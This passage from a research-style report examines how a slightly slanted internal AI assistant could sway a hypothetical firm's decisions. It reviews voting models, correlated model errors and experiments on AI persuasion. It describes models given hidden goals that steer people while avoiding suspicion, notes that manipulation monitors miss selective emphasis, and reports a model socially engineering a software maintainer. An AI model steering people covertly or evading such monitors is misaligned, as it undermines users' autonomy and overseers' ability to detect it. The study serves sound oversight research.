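A shared source that is wrong can overturn even a clear preference. By a threshold that Karge uses, a large group will reliably choose the better option despite such a source only if staff copy it with a probability below *d* / (1 + *d*), where *d* is the margin by which unaided staff favour that option. For a 60 to 40 split, *d* is 0.2 and the threshold is one in six. Staff who followed a shared summary 40% of the time would be well above that threshold.

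Staff can also weaken a slant by following the assistant less often, but much of the effect on the vote can remain. If they followed it 20% of the time instead of 40%, each person's probability of choosing behavioural testing would fall from 52% to 51%, but behavioural testing would still win 74% of the time among 1,001 independent voters. The staff would also lose half the benefit of the assistant's good advice. They could do better by correcting for the slant, but they would need to know its direction and size. If they overcorrected to 49%, interpretability would win 74% of the time.

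Earlier research reviewed in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that decision-makers often overvalue their own estimates and undervalue other people's, which reduces the effect of good and slanted advice alike. People may also correct for a particular bias they expect. In the experiments in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), advice from an AI model made people's choices converge, even though it tended to agree with whoever asked, which alone would have pushed choices apart. Participants may have expected this sycophancy and allowed for it. But while most people who use AI models have come across flattery, Northmere's staff have no particular reason to suspect that their assistant favours behavioural testing.

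Staff who discount what the assistant says may also still trust colleagues who repeat it. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) cites experiments in which individuals and small groups often treated correlated signals as independent. If three colleagues separately asked the assistant and reported the same answer, their reports would look like three pieces of evidence.

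### One model for everybody

The voting model assumes that the same slant reaches every voter, which is realistic if a company has a single internal assistant. If half the staff used another assistant with no slant, the average probability of a vote for behavioural testing would be 51%, and behavioural testing would win 74% of the time in the large independent body. If the other assistant had an equal and opposite slant, the two would cancel out on average.

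Researchers call the reliance of many decision-makers on one system algorithmic monoculture. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that it can do harm even when the system is the most accurate one available. In their model, two firms hire from the same pool of candidates. Each can use its own evaluator or a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. Under fairly general conditions, each firm does best by choosing the algorithm, but together they would hire better people if neither used it. When both use it, the firm that picks second hires the next candidate on a ranking whose errors have already affected the first choice, whereas its own evaluator would have assessed the remaining candidates independently.

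*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that in a general version of this hiring model, firms that each pursue their own interest get at least half the total value they could have achieved together. The proof assumes that every source of advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If there is no limit on how far advice can violate this condition, there is no limit on the potential loss. An assistant violates the condition if it slants its advice strongly towards a worse option, but not if it slightly favours one of two equally good options.

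A second opinion from the same model adds little information. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.68 between the forecasting errors of copies of the same model, so ten copies are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less often than one copy alone.

Models from different suppliers are more independent than that, but less independent than their number suggests. Kohli tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, and found them worth about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions; if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. *SynthAVE* (2026) found that 21 judge configurations were worth about 2.6 votes, with a correlation of 0.53 within model families and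 0.34 across them. Spiro found a much higher correlation, 0.77, between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions.

These tests mostly used older models, but newer ones may be no better. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third by chance. It also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different suppliers.

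Choosing a checker from another model family also helps less than one would expect from the correlation between models' errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, read the verdicts of 15 models from their internal activations. With one method, pairing across families lowered the correlation of errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share depends on each model's error rate as well as on the correlation, so a checker's lower accuracy can cancel out the benefit of its greater independence.

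*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) found that estimates of monoculture depend partly on how independent models are assumed to behave, and can almost disappear when that assumption changes. For example, two independent models may fail on the same question simply because it is hard. Kohli accounted for difficulty by grouping questions according to how much human annotators disagreed about them, and most of the shortfall in the panels' accuracy remained.

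Correlated errors on factual questions are only indirect evidence about slants. If Northmere's slant comes from training data that most suppliers share, such as a literature with more papers on behavioural testing, a rival's model may well have the same slant. If someone tampered with the assistant's instructions, the rival's model should be unaffected, so a disagreement between the two would be informative. A misaligned model's private aim is probably closer to the tampering case, although models with similar training might acquire similar aims.

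There is also little evidence so far that correlated models make people's errors more alike. Spiro looked at 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT. Forecasts moved in the direction the models favoured, but Spiro found no significant effect of the models after accounting for movement towards the true answer. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the estimated size. Metaculus forecasters were also far more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them. Staff have more reason to copy an assistant that is usually right.

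### What the model leaves out

Most organisations rarely vote. People give reasons, and one researcher with a decisive experiment can outweigh a hundred people with weakly held opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes deliberation as people sharing their sources, which gives each person a broader basis for judgement but makes their judgements more alike. Deliberation helps most when people start with different sources. People who have all read the assistant's summaries have less to share in a meeting, and Braha and de Aguiar cite research showing that groups can make mistakes by counting widely shared evidence several times.

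The model also fixes the two options in advance. In practice, an assistant that drafts the plans influences which options reach the meeting. The model also leaves out changes over time. One year's budget determines who works at Northmere the next year, and a department with more behavioural testers may start the next vote at 53% support. Bad results, however, would push support back down.

To apply the model to a real organisation, someone would have to measure the baseline, meaning how staff would divide without the assistant, and how much a slanted answer sways its reader. The baseline is hard to measure once everyone uses the assistant, so it is best to record it before introducing a new one. Even with a known baseline, detecting a two-point shift takes about 5,000 independent observations, which is more than the number of employees at Northmere.

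The correlation between staff matters at least as much, since it accounts for the difference between 90% and 55% in the large body. A company could estimate it from past votes or from independent ratings of the same proposals. For panels of AI advisers, Sasahara and colleagues suggest comparing how often the advisers split with how often independent advisers would. Fewer splits than expected can indicate dependence, but can also mean the questions were easy.

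A company would also need to know how many people's views count in a decision, whether they read separate answers or one document, and how many decisions each year are close. If Northmere makes 50 close decisions a year in independent panels of nine, the slant raises the expected number of wins for the side it favours from 25 to about 27.5. Chance alone moves the actual number by three or four, so the annual record would probably look normal even though the slant had changed the outcome of two or three decisions.

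## Experiments on slanted writing assistance and opinion

The voting model assumed, for illustration, that staff adopted the assistant's recommendation 40% of the time. To measure the real rate, a company would have to give some employees a slanted assistant and others a fair one, then compare their decisions. The closest experiments so far use writing assistants that favour one side of a public question, and measure what people write with them and what they think afterwards. The results apply whether the slant is deliberate or accidental, as with the voting model.

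### A writing assistant that takes sides

For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues recruited 1,506 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Each wrote at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society, on a page that looked like a Reddit discussion. A control group of 507 wrote without help, 508 had an assistant that favoured social media, and 491 had one that opposed it. About a second and a half after a participant stopped typing, a suggested continuation appeared in grey, which they could accept word by word, ignore, or replace by asking for another.

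The assistant was GPT-3, an OpenAI model, with a hidden instruction to explain why social media is good or why it is bad. An employee who tampered with an internal assistant's standing instructions would use much the same method. In early trials, GPT-3 followed the writer's direction when the writer argued firmly for the other side, so the researchers added a reminder of the assigned side just before the writer's latest sentence. In the experiment itself, 86% of the full sentences the assistant suggested supported its assigned side and 8% were balanced, a much heavier slant than Northmere's 55 in 100.

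Another 500 people then judged the posts sentence by sentence. In the control group, 38% of sentences argued that social media is bad for society and 28% that it is good. Participants with the favourable assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that it is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. On a scale from −1 (bad) to 1 (good), each assistant moved the average post by about 0.29, or half a standard deviation (*d* = 0.5).

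Some of this effect came from haste. The shift was 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds and 0.20 among those who took four to six minutes. But few participants simply let the assistant write for them. They wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and only 11.5% came entirely from the assistant.

Participants took the attitude survey after writing. In the control group, 35% said social media is good for society and 33% said it is not. Among people who had used the favourable assistant, 45% said it is good (*d* = 0.22). The critical assistant moved opinion the other way (*d* = 0.19).

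The assistants therefore changed people's texts more than twice as much as their opinions. The texts may matter more in an organisation. A researcher at Northmere who drafts a plan with the assistant might return to their earlier view within a week, but the plan stays in the shared folder, where the team leader reads it as the researcher's considered judgement.

Few participants noticed the slant. Only 10% said the assistant's suggestions were not balanced and reasonable when it agreed with them. This rose to 30% when it disagreed with them, but even then more than half called the suggestions balanced. At Northmere, complaints about a slant towards behavioural testing would therefore come mostly from people who already preferred interpretability, and their colleagues could easily attribute the complaints to loyalty to their field.

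At the end, the researchers also asked participants what they had thought of social media before the task. The assistants had shifted these answers too, by 14% of a standard deviation, although random assignment should have made the groups' answers similar. Some participants may have misremembered their earlier view, and others may have wanted to seem consistent. Either way, if a company asks its staff what they believed before the assistant arrived, the assistant may already have influenced the baseline.

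### The 2026 experiments and the failure of warnings

Jakesch and colleagues deliberately chose social media as a mild topic, because people have mixed views on it and are willing to reconsider them. They left open whether an assistant could move entrenched opinions. Sterling Williams-Ceci, a doctoral student at Cornell University, and colleagues tested harder topics in two experiments that *Science Advances* published in March 2026. Williams-Ceci told PsyPost, in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, that they did the work partly because automatic suggestions have become so common, for example in Gmail and Google Docs.

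The experiments had 2,582 participants, according to Asia Business Daily's *AI Editing Changes Thinking Too... Warnings About Biased Writing Prove Ineffective*. The topics included standardised testing in education, the death penalty and voting rights for people with felony convictions, as Science News reported in *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Many people have firm opinions on the death penalty before they write about it, so a shift in opinion about it is harder to dismiss than a shift in opinion about social media.

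Participants moved towards the assistant's position by roughly half a point on a scale from 1 to 5, according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. Many people may have moved slightly, or a minority may have moved a lot. The difference would matter in a vote, where only people near the middle are likely to change sides. Most participants thought the suggestions were reasonable and didn't notice the slant or the change in their own attitude. The shift also appeared in people who didn't accept the suggested text.

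Warnings made little difference, whether participants received them before or after writing. Particle.news describes them as warnings or disclaimers about possible bias or misinformation, so they resemble the notices many companies already show beside a chat window.

The warnings plausibly failed for two reasons. People told that an assistant may be biased look for suggestions that seem biased, and most participants thought these suggestions were reasonable. A notice given after the writing can't change which arguments the writer has considered, and the writer may already regard them as their own. A more specific warning might work better, but Northmere could write one only after finding and measuring the slant, and at that point it would do better to fix the assistant.

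The failure also weakens a common defence of internal assistants, that employees know the tool is fallible and use it accordingly. Knowing this helps employees question a doubtful claim, but it helps much less when the assistant makes fair points that all favour one side.

### How writing can change the writer

One explanation for these shifts is self-persuasion, in which people who write in favour of a view move towards it. Psychologists have proposed two ways this could happen. According to self-perception theory, people without a settled attitude infer what they think partly from what they do, so someone who has just written three sentences praising social media may conclude that they like it. People with a settled opinion may change it after arguing against it, because the mismatch between what they said and what they believe is uncomfortable. In both cases writers partly persuade themselves,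 which would help to explain why so few participants felt that the assistant had influenced them.

Jakesch and colleagues favour an explanation of this kind but don't claim to have established it. They also considered whether the assistant simply gave people new arguments. They would then have expected a gradual change over the course of a post, but the slant was there from the opening sentence. This is fairly weak evidence against the idea, because the suggestions affected the text directly and would have tilted the opening sentence even if the writer's opinion changed only later, or never. The control group saw no suggestions, so comparison with it can't separate the effect of writing with one-sided suggestions from the effect of reading them.

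Participants might also have deferred to the assistant as an authority, since 84% of those it agreed with called it knowledgeable, and only 15% of those it disagreed with said it wasn't knowledgeable. However, their comments gave little sign that they felt obliged to go along with it. Few participants seem to have been trying to please the researchers, because only about 14% guessed that the experiment might be about the assistant's effect on opinions.

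The best evidence for self-persuasion in the 2023 data is that the assistant strongly influenced people who accepted many of its suggestions. But people accepted more suggestions when they already agreed with the assistant, and the study did not randomly assign them to accept or refuse. The 2026 finding that opinions shifted even when people did not accept suggestions counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which people come to believe the words they adopt as their own.

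*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the two. The researchers interviewed 19 people immediately after a writing session with a slanted assistant, while replaying the session keystroke by keystroke, and analysed the logs of 1,291 sessions. Writers normally begin by searching their memory for something to say. With the assistant, a suggestion often arrived before they had finished searching, and they turned to judging whether they agreed with it. If a suggestion raised a topic, that topic was much more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text the writer accepted directly. A writer could therefore reject a suggestion about cyberbullying and still write a paragraph on the subject.

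The people interviewed felt fully in control because they could always edit the final text. They controlled the wording but had less control over the agenda, and they couldn't easily notice the ideas they would have had if the assistant had appeared two seconds later.

This account fits a workplace better than one in which employees paste in whatever the assistant writes. A team leader at Northmere might rewrite the assistant's draft plan and keep none of its phrases, yet still organise the new version around the speed of results because the draft did. Anyone comparing the two documents would see heavy human editing and might conclude that the assistant had contributed little.

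People also argue less with an AI than with another person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking to a chatbot and others that they were talking to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies. It was instructed to argue against each participant's initial position. Participants who believed they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought it had no real opinions or that its position was fixed, so participants may have seen little point in objecting.

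Only the label differed, so better arguments from the AI can't explain the result. It suggests that staff would resist a weak case for behavioural testing less if it came from the assistant than if it came from a colleague. Unlike the participants, employees have a reason to object, because an objection usually gets them a revised draft. It is less clear whether they object to a draft's emphasis, as opposed to its errors.

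### Persuasion in open conversation

Most experiments on AI and opinion test a model instructed to change a person's mind in conversation. This is more direct than a slanted writing assistant, which does not disclose that it is trying to persuade anyone. *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) covers two years of work on direct persuasion by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI. Its researchers ran dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants and found that AI systems can outperform human experts at changing people's views in short text conversations.

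The institute's largest study of opinion is *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. In it, 76,977 participants talked with 19 language models about 707 political issues, and the researchers checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on the institute's research, Gausen (2025) put the persuasive effect of leading models at 12 to 16 percentage points.

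*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters in 18,978 conversations. The experts chose their issues, did research in advance, practised for hours and could win £1,000 bonuses, but the AI systems were still more persuasive. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, puts the margin over the elite debaters and canvassers at about five points. In another of the experiments, an AI was nearly three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to Save the Children, so the influence extended to people's actions as well as their stated beliefs.

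These effects are larger than one should expect from a single nudge. The models could argue for one side throughout the conversation, and an internal assistant that did so on a question of research strategy would quickly attract attention. The reason for the models' advantage is more relevant to a slant. Hackenburg and colleagues traced it mainly to how much information an AI can bring into a conversation quickly. When they limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, coached experts could match it. In a debate, the other side can supply its own information. Northmere's assistant has no opponent, and the researcher asks it for a literature summary because nobody has time to read the literature, so it provides most of the information on both sides.

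Models may also try to influence people without being told to. The AI Security Institute reports that during its own testing in the summer of 2026, a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge used social engineering on the maintainer of an open-source project to try to get malicious code accepted. As in the Claude Mythos 5 incident, the model was trying to finish its current task, so the incident isn't evidence of a lasting aim.

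Tadepalli doubts that any of these findings carry over to ordinary life. Every political campaign and intelligence agency has access to persuasive AI, yet Tadepalli finds no evidence of comparable effects outside studies. The AI Security Institute has likewise said that there is little evidence so far of malicious persuasion by AI at scale. This is a serious objection to forecasts about elections, where a campaign must first get voters to have the conversation and rival campaigns are talking to the same voters. It is a weaker objection inside a company, where conditions are in this respect closer to those of an experiment. Employees start the conversation themselves, they read the answer because they need it, and there may be no rival assistant.

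### From paid participants to professional staff

The people in the writing experiments had little at stake. Jakesch and colleagues paid them $1.50 for a task that took about six minutes, and their views on social media had no consequences for them. Northmere's researchers have expertise and a stake in the result, which should make them harder to influence. But they are often in a hurry, and hurrying nearly doubled the effect on writing in the 2023 experiment. An expert may also have no settled opinion to defend when a technical question is close.

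The "expert humans" in the persuasion studies were the persuaders, not the audience. There is much less direct evidence on professionals as the audience. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 50 practising analysts went with an AI agent's randomly assigned preference on 86% of analytical decisions. This at least makes it hard to assume that expertise protects people. The trial measured choices between defensible options and did not follow the analysts' opinions over time.

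*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024) reports one of the more useful experiments on repeated exposure. Participants judged whether groups of 12 faces looked more sad or happy. They did 150 trials alone. In another 300 trials, they gave an answer, saw the answer of an AI with a known bias, and could then change their own. They changed it in about 33% of trials where the AI disagreed and 0.3% where it agreed, and the exposure increased the bias in their own judgements.

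The 33% switching rate corresponds to the 40% in the voting model. If Northmere's staff followed the assistant at that lower rate, a 55 to 45 slant would raise each person's chance of choosing behavioural testing from 50% to about 51.6%, instead of 52%. The comparison is rough because judging a crowd of faces is a quick perceptual task and participants saw the AI's verdict each time, whereas a slanted summary may not contain a verdict.

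The institute has also studied people who use AI companions over longer periods. Gausen reports that these users came to want more of the AI's company while enjoying it less. This is evidence that repeated use can change a person's relationship with an AI. However, the finding concerns attachment, and a work assistant that writes summaries may not produce much attachment.

How long a change of opinion lasts is also uncertain. Jakesch and colleagues surveyed people in the same session and thought the shift was probably transient. That would be reassuring for a single conversation, but an employee who uses the same assistant every day receives the next nudge before the last one has faded, so a short-lived effect could persist for as long as the slant does. Repetition might instead weaken the effect, if staff learned to notice the assistant's habits. Experiments with six minutes of writing or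 300 judgements of faces are too short to distinguish between these possibilities.

The slant at Northmere is also weaker, and the effect of this difference can at least be estimated. When the 2023 assistant wrote full sentences, 86% supported its side and at most 6% supported the other, a gap of at least 80 points. The gap was smaller, at least 43 points, when the participant had already begun the sentence. At Northmere it is ten points. If opinions shift in proportion to the gap, the ten-point rise in favourable answers that Jakesch and colleagues observed would shrink to between one and a little over two points. That is close to the two points in the voting model, but nobody has tested whether the effect is proportional, and a weak slant might have no effect on people who barely read the suggestions.

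The same arithmetic explains why researchers use such heavy slants. Halving the size of an effect quadruples the number of participants needed to detect it. To detect a shift between a quarter and an eighth as large with the same reliability, Jakesch and colleagues would have needed roughly 10,000 to 30,000 people in each group instead of 500.

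## Experiments on steered choices and whether people notice

Nudges matter to an organisation only if they change what people decide. In several experiments, researchers have written a hidden preference into an assistant's instructions, let people make a choice with its help and then asked whether they noticed anything. This steering was deliberate, but most of the results also apply to an accidental slant.

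### Wrong answers to business questions

Anthropic's *Sabotage evaluations for frontier models* (2024) included an early test of this kind, called "human decision sabotage". Participants used an AI model to help them make fictional business decisions based on more material than they could absorb without it. The model's secret task was to lead them to the wrong decision without arousing suspicion. Some versions of the model pushed harder than others, and a control version didn't try to influence anyone. Participants then rated how suspicious the model's behaviour had been.

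People who used the most aggressive version were less likely to decide correctly, but they were also more suspicious. The subtler versions had no statistically significant effect on decisions. The Claude models of 2024 therefore seemed unable to influence people without being noticed. Many participants spotted the attempt, or discovered it when they checked the model's work. Others accepted the advice without question, and Anthropic thought their mistakes might have come from apathy or excessive trust rather than skilful manipulation.

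The experiment was small, so it may have failed to detect an effect of the subtle versions. The decisions also had correct answers, so a careful participant could find errors, whereas Northmere's literature summary contains none.

### Sponsored books

A choice between books is closer to Northmere's problem, because there is usually no wrong answer. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 regular e-book readers each chose one title from a catalogue of about 5,500, expecting to receive it. The researchers' software secretly marked a random fifth of the books on offer as sponsored, so these were on average no better or worse than the rest. Some participants used an ordinary search page, and the others talked to a shopping assistant running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

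| Condition | Treatment of sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Identification score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Top of the results, no label | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat, placement only | Shown first, neutral description | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat, persuasion | Assistant had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chat, disclosed persuasion | Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
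| Chat, concealed persuasion | Assistant had instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time. Putting sponsored books first made little difference, but when an assistant argued for them, people picked them nearly three times as often as they did with search. The five models did not differ significantly.

The identification score measures whether people could tell which books the system had favoured. Participants who reported bias named the books they suspected, and their score was the share of those books that were sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero. The average reached only 35.1% even when participants were warned and could see the labels. Some may have noticed the labels but not considered an openly sponsored recommendation biased, so this figure probably understates what they saw. The disclosure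 also did little to protect their choices, since the fall in selections of sponsored books from 61.2% to 55.5% was not statistically significant.

The assistant that concealed its aim is the most relevant to diffuse manipulation. Its effect, measured against placement alone, was about two-fifths that of unconcealed persuasion, and its identification score was about half as high. As in Anthropic's test, reducing suspicion also reduced influence, but this time it didn't eliminate it. Better models may partly explain the difference. It is also easier to steer someone between two good novels than towards a wrong answer, and with about 400 people in each condition, the researchers could detect smaller effects.

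Salvi and colleagues also found that the assistants rarely invented facts. They praised sponsored books, related them to the reader's tastes, and gave the other books caveats or flat descriptions. Tactics that made the alternatives look worse were the most strongly associated with a sponsored choice. This is only a correlation, because the models adapted their tactics to each conversation. When the assistants had to hide their aim, the gap in flat descriptions between sponsored and other books shrank from 42 percentage points to 8, but the gap in caveats shrank only from 55 points to 38. Northmere's summary uses the same tactic when it treats failed replications unevenly.

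Afterwards, participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between conditions. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again. The share fell by about five percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions, so most people who had kept a book still chose it. That was reasonable, since the book might suit them, but it suggests that if Northmere discovered the slant and told its staff, many of them would go on defending the plans they had already made.

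### Manipulative language and actual influence

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested how far an AI assistant's manner predicts its influence, which bears on whether people could recognise a manipulative assistant that way. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* reports nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave their view of a public policy, their preferred split between a safe and a risky investment fund, or their preference between two invented food supplements. They then discussed the question with Gemini 3 Pro and answered again. They also faced decisions that seemed to have real consequences, such as whether to donate part of their bonus to a campaign group.

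One version of the model had a hidden goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Another had the same hidden goal without those instructions, and was told not to deceive anyone or make up information. A control group read cards that favoured one side, so the comparison measures only what a conversation adds to one-sided reading.

In the policy conversations, another AI model checked each reply for eight tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the version with manipulative instructions and 8.8% from the version without them. Both versions changed people's views and got them to agree to sign a petition more often than the cards did, but the two versions did not differ significantly from each other. In exploratory correlations, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of belief, so they may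 have backfired, while attacks on opponents were associated with more.

In the other two subjects, the manipulative instructions did lead more people to strengthen an existing preference about investments and more people to switch supplements. Akbulut and colleagues counted manipulative tactics only in the policy conversations, so it is unclear whether more frequent manipulation explains these differences.

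*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) reports a second experiment with similar results, in which 1,035 people asked an assistant for everyday advice, such as whether to start investing. Some of the assistants had a hidden incentive. The researchers scored the conversations with four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion, but the scores did not track how much people's beliefs changed. Language models that predicted the change directly did better, with correlations of roughly 0.3 to 0.5. Shen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which a hidden incentive alone was almost as effective as explicit psychological tactics.

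The model's goal probably accounts for most of the effect. A model with a preferred conclusion can steer people by selecting and arranging ordinary arguments, without frightening anyone. The eight tactics in the Google DeepMind studies did not include omission or uneven emphasis, so those studies would have classed Northmere's summary as free of manipulation. A monitor that looks for manipulative language could therefore miss an assistant that is changing people's decisions.

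The results of these experiments also carry over poorly from one setting to another. The model was most effective on finance and least effective on health, and participants in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. The figures for books or funds are therefore not a reliable guide to what would happen to a research budget.

### Noticing steering and resisting it

More than half of the book buyers who had seen a warning and labels still chose a sponsored book, so recognising influence and resisting it may be separate problems. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2026) measured both. In the study, 150 people used an assistant to plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation. At ten fixed points, the assistant had instructions to flatter the user, favour a brand, claim human experiences, bring up an unrequested topic or give harmful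 advice. Participants could click a flag beside any message they thought was manipulative.

A separate program, which appeared as a cartoon dog, could help them. The researchers randomly divided participants into five groups of 30:

- The control group had no help.
- One group read about the five tactics beforehand.
- Another read about them and also wrote an example.
- For a fourth group, the dog barked when the program detected a tactic, named the tactic and asked a question about the exchange, which users could dismiss.
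- The last group got the same warnings but had to type a reply before continuing.

Across the experiment, 80% of participants flagged none of the manipulative messages. The control group followed 71.7% of the manipulative suggestions, compared with 53.7% in the group with dismissible warnings. The other three groups followed between 59% and 63%, which was not significantly different from the control group's rate. One suggestion was a hotel that cost more and had worse ratings than a nearby alternative. Half of the control group chose it, but only 13% of the group with dismissible warnings did.

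Those warnings changed people's decisions but had little effect on how often they reported manipulation. People who were warned flagged 4.3% of manipulative messages, compared with 3.7% in the control group, and were no more likely to say afterwards that manipulation had been present. People flagged claims of human experience more often than any other tactic, 14% of the time, but still followed 73.3% of the suggestions that came with them. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite another experiment in which people recognised that an assistant was steering them but still often chose the option it promoted.

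Flagging a message depends on both noticing it and bothering to report it. People who had just dismissed a warning may have seen no point in flagging something the program had already caught. When asked directly to rate the presence of manipulation on a seven-point scale, participants in every group averaged between 3.1 and 3.6, which suggests that some had a vague suspicion they never reported. Employees with a deadline would probably behave similarly.

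The dismissible warnings did better than the general notices in the writing experiments, perhaps because they arrived just before a decision and referred to a particular message. But they may also have made people less willing to take good advice, which the compliance rate doesn't measure because it covers only manipulative suggestions. People had some reason to become more wary, since the program also warned about roughly four of the 18 messages that the researchers had meant to be harmless. With 30 people per group, the experiment was also too small to establish whether requiring a reply made the warnings less effective.

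A company could run a similar program alongside its internal assistant, and it would probably catch crude steering, but it depends on finding a tactic in the conversation. In the hotel example, the assistant had instructions to describe one hotel warmly in two or three sentences and the other in one plain sentence. Northmere's literature summary would contain very little for the program to detect.

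### What people repeat to their colleagues

An assistant's influence can also reach employees through their colleagues. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024) tested whether an assistant's words and topics carry over into conversations between people.

In the first experiment, 97 people answered customer complaints with help from ChatGPT, which had hidden instructions to be either warm or formal. Each participant then spent about five minutes talking face to face, without the assistant, to an interviewer who didn't know which version they had used. The questions included how a customer service team should approach complaints. On average, a participant's utterance shared 3.00 words with the text their own assistant had shown them and 2.79 with text from the other version. This comparison accounts for words that anyone doing the task would use. The difference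 was small but statistically significant.

In the second experiment, 69 people in 20 teams spent 40 minutes on a puzzle over video while a voice assistant gave scripted hints. Teams talked more about whatever the assistant had just mentioned and adopted some of its terms. When its hints were useless, they resisted its terms for the main parts of the puzzle but still adopted those for minor parts. Most participants didn't consider the assistant a member of the team, and they generally didn't trust it.

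People can be expected to discuss a hint they have just heard, and Riedl and colleagues think a static sheet of instructions would probably have similar effects. The assistant in the experiments also wasn't trying to steer a decision. The experiments therefore support only one step in the Northmere story, in which a researcher reads that behavioural testing gives usable results sooner and brings up speed at the next meeting. Colleagues who have never asked the assistant about the question then spend ten minutes discussing speed. They have no transcript that might make them suspicious, and they would attribute the argument to the researcher.

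### Staff reports as an alarm

Companies have good reason to give employees a way to report manipulation. When the book assistant persuaded people without concealment, 22.3% reported bias, and about 80% of the books they named were sponsored. If Northmere's assistant pushed behavioural testing that hard, the company would receive hundreds of reports, most of them correct about what it was favouring.

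A small slant would be much harder to detect from people's reports of bias, partly because people also report bias when nobody is trying to persuade them. The published scores imply that about 10% of participants reported bias in the chat with neutral descriptions, and they were usually wrong about which books it had favoured. Concealed persuasion changed about 14 choices in every 100 but raised the share reporting bias only to 14.6%, or about five more reports per 100 participants.

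Suppose reports rise in proportion to the change in choices, which nobody has tested. A two-point shift, as in the voting model, would then add about 0.7 reports per 100 people. If Northmere surveyed all 3,000 employees, it would receive about 310 reports instead of 290, while chance alone would typically move the total by about 16. To notice the increase, it would also need to know that 290 was normal. If it waited for employees to come forward instead of surveying them, it would probably hear from far fewer.

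The direction of the reports would be more informative than their number. Northmere should ask which option the assistant seemed to favour, because random complaints would tend to point both ways, whereas a real slant should produce more complaints in one direction. Even then, supporters of interpretability might complain more often just because they disliked fair advice. A lack of complaints would be weak evidence that the assistant was fair, and very weak evidence if the model was trying to avoid notice.

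Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour and involved people who had not used the assistant before and had little at stake. Trust built up over months of use could make people easier to steer. In the AI Watchdog experiment, people who trusted AI more followed more of the manipulative suggestions, although the researchers measured trust only afterwards. None of the experiments followed specialists through a long decision in their own field, where they would see results along the way and colleagues could object.

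The experiments on choices also tested people one at a time, so they don't show whether a group would notice what its members had missed. Colleagues who compared a heavily slanted assistant's answers might discover that it had given them all the same advice. But if ten people at Northmere asked the assistant separately, an average of 5.5 would be told that behavioural testing was the better choice, and they would probably conclude that the assistant had no fixed view.

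## Observed effects of AI models across large numbers of users

A slant too slight for ten colleagues to notice might be detectable across ten thousand documents. The best public evidence of this kind comes from peer review at AI conferences. Several reviewers assess and score each submitted paper, then an area chair, usually a more senior researcher, weighs the reviews and recommends whether to accept it. Thousands of individual judgements feed into the institution's decisions, much as they do at Northmere. Reviewers mostly chose their own AI tools, so any shared slant was presumably unintended.

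### Estimating the share of AI text

People and software both struggle to tell whether an AI model wrote a particular peer review. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimated the share of AI text across a conference's reviews without classifying them individually.

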